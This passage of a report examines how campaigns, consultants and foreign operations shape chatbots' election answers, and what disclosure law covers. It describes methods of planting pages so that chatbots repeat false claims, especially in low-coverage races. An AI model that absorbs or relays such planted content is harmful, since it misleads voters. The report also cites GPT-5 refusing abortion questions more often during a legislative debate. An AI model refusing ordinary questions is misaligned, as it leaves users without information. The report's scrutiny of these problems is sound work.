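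Both results could be correct. NewsGuard started from stories that the network had published, so its questions were probably more likely to involve subjects that few other sites had covered. The disagreement is mainly about the cause, which matters for elections. If volume alone can groom a model, a rich group could shift answers about any candidate by publishing millions of pages. If the cause is data voids, the same pages would do little in a Senate race but could dominate the answers about an obscure one, and a few good articles might be enough to counter them. The academic test was small and preliminary, but its explanation better fits Wack's findings and the success of the Ballot Brief, a tiny operation.

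The two explanations can also overlap. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up and reinforce it. In that case, the volume of false coverage helps fill a void where there is no other information.

Israel, like Russia, has taken an interest in chatbots. In 2025 the American firm Clock Tower X disclosed in a foreign-agent filing that its work for Israel included websites and other content meant to influence GPT's answers. The filing shows what the firm agreed to do, but not whether the content was false or changed any answers.

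In 2026, a BBC reporter showed how little effort it can take to plant false claims in chatbots' answers. He published a page of made-up claims about himself on his own website, and ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated them. No other page contradicted him because nobody else had written on the subject. Almost nothing has been written about the life and views of a first-time school board candidate either, so false claims about her could also go uncontradicted.

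Isabel Linzer, an elections analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CyberScoop for *AI is getting better at election facts* that information operations now structure their material to rank higher in AI answers. Their methods, which are clear pages, direct answers and repetition across several sites, are much the same as an honest campaign's, so a chatbot can't distinguish the two by the format of the page.

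### False claims that chatbots reject

Chatbots did much better when researchers tested them on well-known false claims about elections. In the Brennan Center's test, every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even after the researchers repeatedly challenged its answers. This surprised Norden, who had expected the chatbots to end up agreeing with the user. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or sympathized with his suspicions, but still presented the evidence against the conspiracy theories.

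De la Fuente and colleagues got similar results with leading questions about noncitizen voting, voting machines and mail ballots. No model affirmed the false claims in more than 4% of its English answers. Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its English answers, and Gemini in 18%. This is less reassuring, because a voter who already believes a claim may take a vague answer as support.

NPR and NewsGuard tested newer falsehoods in July 2026. They asked the six most popular chatbots in the US 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the user at the beginning, analyze the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion.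 On average, the chatbots did all three about three-quarters of the time.

That was a strict standard. Meta AI, for example, failed on a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France because it presented the story as reported fact and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. When the testers counted a failure only if a falsehood went unchallenged, chatbots did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked the stories most of the time, but Bing's usually did not. This matters because many more voters read such summaries than ask a chatbot.

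Reporters or fact-checkers had already noticed most of the claims in these tests. Norden expects false claims about the 2026 election to follow familiar themes, so he is fairly hopeful that chatbots will recognize them. But a lie about one candidate's voting record may not fit any theme. Even a published correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the false claims.

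Small falsehoods may also be harder for chatbots to reject than big ones. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes tests in which many chatbots answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news correctly, but did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. For example, a chatbot that would correct a question assuming massive election fraud may not correct one assuming that a commissioner voted against a shelter in March, when she actually abstained.

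Chatbots also struggle to identify fake images. When the Brennan Center asked chatbots whether AI-generated pictures of supposed election fraud were real, all of them did poorly. They attributed fakes to real events and sometimes said images they had made themselves were real. A voter who asks a chatbot to check a damaging fake picture of a candidate could end up more convinced that it is real.

### What the companies do about it

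Chatbots' main protection against false election material is that they rely on news outlets and government sites, so a planted page has to compete with those sources. This protection is weaker where reliable publishers block AI crawlers and unreliable ones don't, as Dewey Square found. Google's spam rules may also keep some planted pages out of its search results.

Some companies also check the finished answer. A Google spokesperson told Schaul and Duncan that the company's systems automatically compare AI Mode's statements with trusted data sources. OpenAI and Anthropic cited their partnerships with Democracy Works for voting information, but neither partnership prevented the errors in the voter guides. Most of the guides included a warning that they could be wrong or referred voters to an official site, but these warnings often came below hundreds of words of confidently worded, partly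 incorrect text.

When a specific problem becomes public, the companies can act quickly. After The Washington Post told OpenAI about its results, the share of ChatGPT answers citing the Ballot Brief fell from 22% to 4%. Amazon stopped Alexa from writing voter guides. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions its search engine had failed, the search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them. But during the same weeks, Claude went from citing established nonprofit guides to frequently linking to the Ballot Brief, and Anthropic didn't explain why.

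These fixes depended on someone running thousands of tests and then calling the company's press office. A candidate for a state legislature can report a false answer through a feedback button, but she probably can't count on a response before the election. Publishing her own accurate page is slower than a fix by the company and doesn't remove the false page, but it gives the chatbot another source to find.

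### Has a US campaign planted falsehoods?

No public evidence shows that a US campaign has planted false pages for chatbots to repeat, and campaigns and their consultants have not described doing so. American Bridge listed Michael Whatley under the wrong state, but that looks like an ordinary mistake. The ad that GPS Impact found in AI answers may have been accurate, and its makers presumably wrote it for voters rather than for chatbots.

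A campaign also has practical reasons not to publish false material. An opponent who regularly uses a tool such as CampSight could find the false page and give it to a reporter. The resulting news coverage would probably affect chatbots' answers more than the page had. An anonymous supporter has less to lose, though, and a chatbot's citation doesn't show who paid for the page it links to.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Researchers have mostly tested voting rules, national conspiracy theories and prominent races, but planted pages would work best in races that hardly anyone tests. A reporter can catch a wrong congressional district by checking an official map, but somebody would have to read the meeting minutes to catch a false sentence about a county commissioner's vote.

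## What rules apply, and what is argued for and against the practice?

No US election rule seems to deal directly with chatbots' answers. Federal candidates must identify who paid for their websites and for material they pay other sites to publish, but a chatbot can use that material without repeating the notice. Defenders of generative engine optimization (GEO) consider it ordinary publicity that helps voters find candidates whom chatbots would otherwise leave out. Critics object that voters can't tell who influenced an answer and that rich campaigns can buy an advantage. The strength of each argument depends on the method a campaign uses.

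### Notices on websites and paid articles

In US election law, a disclaimer is a notice of who paid for a message. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) rule *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, published online in the government's eCFR, requires one on every public website of a political committee, including those of candidates' campaign committees, parties and super PACs. A congressional candidate who rewrites her website for chatbots therefore still needs a line such as "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee", an example from the FEC's campaign guide *Advertising and disclaimers*. American Bridge's Research Books site also needs a disclaimer, which must add that no candidate authorized the material.

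The rule also applies to anything a committee has "placed or promoted for a fee" on someone else's website, which would include paid placements like those in Visigent's plan. Readers must be able to see the notice without clicking, and its type is large enough if it is as large as most of the surrounding text. A campaign can't avoid the notice requirement by having a consultant write the article.

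The words "or promoted" come from the Federal Election Commission's *Technological Modernization* (2024). A message is promoted for a fee if someone pays a website or platform to increase its "circulation, prominence, or availability" there. GEO is also meant to make a campaign's material more prominent, but the money goes to consultants and web developers, not to the AI company. Some opponents of the change worried that it could cover committees' own staff and technology costs, but the commission replied that it applies only to payments to the site or platform. Staff and technology are the main costs of most GEO work, so a CampSight subscription creates no new duty to inform voters.

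Paid influencers are also exempt. In January 2023 a watchdog group had urged the commission to require notices on content that committees pay influencers to promote, according to Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Files Comment on Federal Election Commission's Technological Modernization Rulemaking* (2023). The commission decided that a committee can pay someone to post to their own followers without a disclaimer, because followers have chosen to receive that person's posts. This reasoning doesn't fit chatbots well, because a voter who reads a chatbot's summary of an influencer's paid video may never have heard of the influencer.

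### How the notice gets lost

Suppose the Sam Jones committee buys an article about housing on a local news site. The required notice appears at the top, and the sixth paragraph explains Jones's proposed tax credit for renters. A chatbot searching for material about rents may use only that paragraph. The voter then reads about the tax credit and sees a small link to the news site, with no sign that Jones paid for the article.

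The FEC's rule doesn't appear to require a notice in this answer, because the committee paid the news site, whose article has its notice, and nobody paid the AI company. The voter would have been better informed if the chatbot had cited Jones's own website, because the link would at least have shown whose site it was.

The commission has already dealt with a similar problem in small online ads. If a full notice would take up more than a quarter of the ad, the ad can briefly state who paid and put the rest no more than one click away. The full notice is also one click away from a chatbot's citation, but voters can't tell from the link that there is a notice.

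### Candidates outside the federal rules

These rules apply only to federal elections, which leaves out many of the candidates in this report. Mike Minogue ran for governor, Dustin Lloyd for a state legislature and Jordan Haines's client for a transit board. Their campaigns are subject to state and local disclaimer rules, which vary. The smallest races, where GEO probably has the largest effect, are all outside the FEC's authority.

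Federal enforcement has also largely stopped. Greenwood (2026), in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, reported three days after the election that the Federal Election Commission had two members, though it needs four for major decisions. It had lacked four members for more than a year and a half, and its backlog of enforcement cases had grown from 154 to 307 in a year.

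The shortage also prevents the commission from issuing advisory opinions, its formal answers to campaigns that aren't sure how a rule applies. A campaign that wanted to know whether the influencer exemption covers a paid Reddit post couldn't have gotten an official answer before the midterms.

### What spending reports reveal

Federal campaigns must publicly report whom they pay, how much and for what purpose once payments to one recipient exceed $200 in an election cycle. If any of Visigent's six secret clients is a federal campaign that pays the firm directly, its reports should list the payments. Massachusetts also publishes state campaigns' spending, so a payment from Minogue's campaign to Visigent would probably appear in the state's records.

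These reports include little about the work itself. The FEC accepts "media consulting" as a description of a payment's purpose and generally doesn't make campaigns list what a consultant then pays to others. A reporter might learn that a campaign paid a consultant $50,000 in September but not which websites got part of the money, and a voter who reads the chatbot's answer is even less likely to find out.

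### Wikipedia and Reddit

Wikipedia's rules apply to every race because they are the website's own rules, not election law. Paid editors must disclose their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. A campaign aide who edits the candidate's article as part of the job counts as a paid editor. An unpaid volunteer doesn't, but the conflict-of-interest guideline discourages both from editing the article directly.

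Paid editors can make the disclosure on their user page, on the discussion page or in the note attached to an edit. Other editors look in all three places, but a chatbot normally doesn't need to check them to summarize the article. The rule therefore helps Wikipedia's volunteers find and remove promotional text but doesn't show the chatbot's user who wrote a sentence.

Reddit asks users to post authentic content and forbids spam and vote manipulation across the site. Moderators can add stricter rules for their own forums. A candidate can generally answer questions under her own name, but a consultant can't run ten accounts that praise each other's comments. One sincere post by a supporter who doesn't mention volunteering for the campaign is harder to classify, and moderators would have trouble detecting the omission.

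### Foreign agents

The rules are stricter for anyone working for a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Foreign Agents Registration Act explains that the law covers public relations work, publicity and political consulting for foreign clients, with some exemptions. Agents must register and conspicuously label the "informational materials" they distribute in the United States. The public knows about Clock Tower X's work for Israel because of this law. A consultant doing the same work for an American candidate would not have to describe it in a public filing.

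Even these labels may not reach a chatbot's user. Under the department's proposed rule changes, the label on an op-ed would go in the byline, signature or author's biography, according to FARA.us' *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*. On an agent's website, it would go on the "home" and "about" pages. A chatbot might retrieve an article from elsewhere on the site without retrieving either page.

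In August 2026 the Justice Department was still considering a final FARA rule that would clarify how to label digital media, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). FARA.us' *Final Rules Finally* notes that the department gave no date for a decision and that former attorney general Pamela Bondi had made enforcing FARA a lower priority.

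### AI election laws and the EU's regulation

Many states have laws on AI in elections, but they mostly cover deepfakes and other synthetic media. Oregon's law requires campaigns to disclose AI-manipulated images, audio and video. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that state officials were investigating an AI-generated video by Jonathan Lockwood, a former congressional candidate, that showed political rivals. New York's law also mentions text, but it applies only to material that realistically depicts something that didn't happen. An accurate housing page written for chatbots doesn't fit either description, and no state law seems to cover GEO itself.

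A federal bill introduced in July 2026 has the same limit. U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026) would require a statement in political ads that contain AI-generated images, audio or video. It wouldn't apply to hundreds of policy pages that a consultant wrote with AI, or to a chatbot's summary of them.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which AI companies that steer chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" might be committing consumer fraud, The New Republic reported. The proposal is aimed at AI companies, not at campaigns that influence chatbots from outside by publishing web pages.

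The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, is broader. It requires a label that identifies the sponsor and leads to details such as the amount paid. The regulation can cover work that a party does in-house as well as paid placements, so some GEO might count as political advertising. Publishers are also supposed to make sure the label stays on an ad when others spread it. This requirement comes closer to solving the problem of the lost notice, but it's unclear whether a chatbot that paraphrases one sentence of an ad is spreading the ad. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply, which may make GEO more attractive to European parties.

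### The letter to seven AI companies

On May 13, 2026, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X. In the letter, which Rep. Lawler's office (2026) published, they argued that chatbots don't give voters neutral answers about candidates. Instead, the answer depends on "whichever side did the most to flood the information environment", and the chatbot presents it with authority. They compared the companies' responsibilities to those of a broadcaster or publisher and asked for written answers to six questions within 30 days:

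1. Which data do the companies use to train their models, and how do they check the sources for reliability and partisan balance?
2. How do they catch biased, inaccurate or partisan information about candidates before users see it?
3. Have they audited their models' answers about federal candidates, and will they publish the methods and results before November?
4. What do they tell users about the sources of political answers, and will they add labels showing sources and confidence?
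5. What do they do when a candidate reports a factual error, and how long does a correction take?
6. Will they promise in writing not to down-rank official campaign websites, congressional websites and other verified sources that candidates control?

Flooding is a much bigger threat to a candidate for county commissioner than to a well-known House member. As evidence that chatbots rely on sites such as Reddit and Yelp, the lawmakers used a ranking of the websites AI models cite most in general, not in answers about elections. Such sites supplied few of the links in States United's count of election answers.

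The sixth question conflicts with the rest of the letter. Lawler and Gottheimer complained that partisan groups shape chatbots' answers, then asked the companies to protect candidates' own websites, which are also partisan. A company that promised this could have trouble down-ranking a campaign site that contained false claims about an opponent. Visigent could also put hundreds of nearly identical policy pages on a client's official site, where the promise would protect them. Incumbents would especially benefit, because the promise would also cover their congressional websites.

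The request has a reasonable basis, because a candidate's website is usually the best source for what the candidate promises. A company could use the site to report those promises, attribute them to the campaign, and rely on other sources to judge whether the plans would work. But the lawmakers' wording seems to rule out weighing campaign sites differently for different questions, as this approach would require.

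The companies' replies don't appear to be public. In a follow-up letter to four federal agencies on July 7, Rep. Lawler's office wrote that the companies had acknowledged their progress and the limits of voluntary safeguards. The lawmakers didn't report whether any company had agreed to the sixth request. They used the replies to argue for a coordinated federal response, but one of the four agencies was the FEC. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), which opens with the lawmakers' request to the FEC, reports that the agency can't enforce campaign finance law.

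### Ordinary publicity or hidden advertising?

The defenders' best example is Mississippi's US Senate race, in which chatbots left out the Democrat for a while. Amanda Litman, who described the omission in the article that Stocktonia reprinted, didn't say which chatbots did this or how often. But States United found similar gaps in answers about governors' races. The Democrat was also a serious contender. Three days after the election, according to Greenwood, the candidate still had a chance of winning the seat.

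It's hard to object to a campaign fixing an omission like that, since voters get a fuller list of candidates and can still choose any of them. But this justifies only the steps needed to fix the omission, perhaps a Ballotpedia entry and a clear website, and not buying articles for a candidate whom chatbots already describe accurately.

More broadly, Thomas Howell of Visigent told Reuters, in a story The Jerusalem Post carried, that if campaigns don't publish the right information, "who knows what the AI engines are going to grab onto". Campaigns have always tried to get their version of events into the sources voters use. Newspaper readers, like chatbot users, don't know which sentences started in a press release, but a reporter and an editor have at least had the chance to check them.

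Critics reply that a chatbot's answer doesn't look like publicity. Meg Schwenzfeier of Caucus AI, whose business depends on campaigns' interest in chatbots, warned in the same story that chatbots "speak very authoritatively" and take in a lot of unvetted material. Most voters tell pollsters they have little trust in AI on politics, which complicates this objection. But those who ask a chatbot about candidates probably trust it more, and many readers of AI search summaries don't realize the summaries are AI-generated.

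Neither side's arguments fit every method:

| Method | Does it fill a gap? | Can voters see who is behind it? | Does money help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pages on the campaign's own site | Often, especially in small races | Usually, if the answer names the site | A little |
| Ballotpedia and Wikipedia entries | Often | Partly, if they check the entry or its history | A little |
| Pitching stories to local reporters | Sometimes | They see the outlet but not the pitch | Some, for staff |
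| Paid articles on other sites | Sometimes | On the page in federal races, but perhaps not in the answer | A lot |
| Hundreds of similar policy pages | Rarely, after the first few | Depends on the site | A lot |
| Reddit posts by undisclosed supporters | Rarely | No | Some |
| Published opposition research | Sometimes | Only if the answer names the group | A lot, for research |

The defense is strongest for the first two methods and less clear for paid articles. Newspapers have long sold space to candidates, and readers accept this because the space is labeled. If a chatbot drops the label, the comparison with ordinary publicity fails, even though the campaign followed the rules. Undisclosed Reddit posts are the hardest to defend because their value depends on readers believing that the writer has no connection to the campaign.

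The objection about money is weaker than the other two for now. The most useful methods are cheap enough for a school board candidate to afford. Tom Steyer's $200 million didn't get him a good place in chatbots' rankings, though he presumably spent little of it on GEO. If someone shows that expensive placements reliably change answers, this objection will become much stronger.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

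Source labels would address the lost notice most directly. A chatbot could write "according to her campaign website" or "in an article that her campaign paid for". Labeling a campaign website is fairly easy because these sites usually identify themselves. To label a paid article, the chatbot has to find the payment notice and connect it to the right paragraph. Regulators could make this easier by requiring the notice in the page's code as well as its visible text, much like the structured data that campaigns already add. Labels would not help when supporters hide their connection to a campaign or when voters skip the labels.

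Public audits would make it easier to notice when answers change. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that occasional tests aren't enough, because chatbots change constantly, personalize their answers and usually leave no public record. Nobody can later check what ChatGPT would have told a particular voter on a given day. Their system, AI Watchman, asks models about hundreds of topics every week. It found that GPT-5 refused to answer questions about abortion more often while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication in 2025. The refusal rate was back to normal a week later.

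Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data can't prove why a model changed. Covering thousands of local candidates would also be expensive. But a public record would give every campaign some of what CampSight and Caucus AI now sell, which would reduce the advantage of better-funded campaigns.

Correction channels, the subject of the lawmakers' fifth question, would help most with simple facts. The Mississippi omission is a good example, because anyone can check the official list of candidates. A candidate could report a scandal that a chatbot had invented. But candidates would also report accurate statements they disliked, and a company might receive thousands of complaints at once in October. The company could limit the channel to claims that official records can settle, such as votes and filing dates, which would exclude disputes about whether a housing plan is "thin".

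Vetted voter guides would leave campaigns the least to manipulate. In 2024 a Stanford-led team built an AI guide based on Ballotpedia's data and tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford University reports that participants rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They also said they were more likely to vote, and their preferred candidates matched their policy views better than in a comparison group that used its usual sources. The results are promising, but participants' ratings can't establish that the guide was accurate, and the current team includes a Ballotpedia director.

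The bigger difficulty is getting people to use such a guide. The researchers note that people who know little about politics are the least likely to consult one, but they may already have ChatGPT on their phones. AI companies could reach them by using the guide's vetted data in their own chatbots, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with Democracy Works' information on how to vote. Someone would still have to collect the positions of every school board candidate, and many candidates would be the only source for their own positions.
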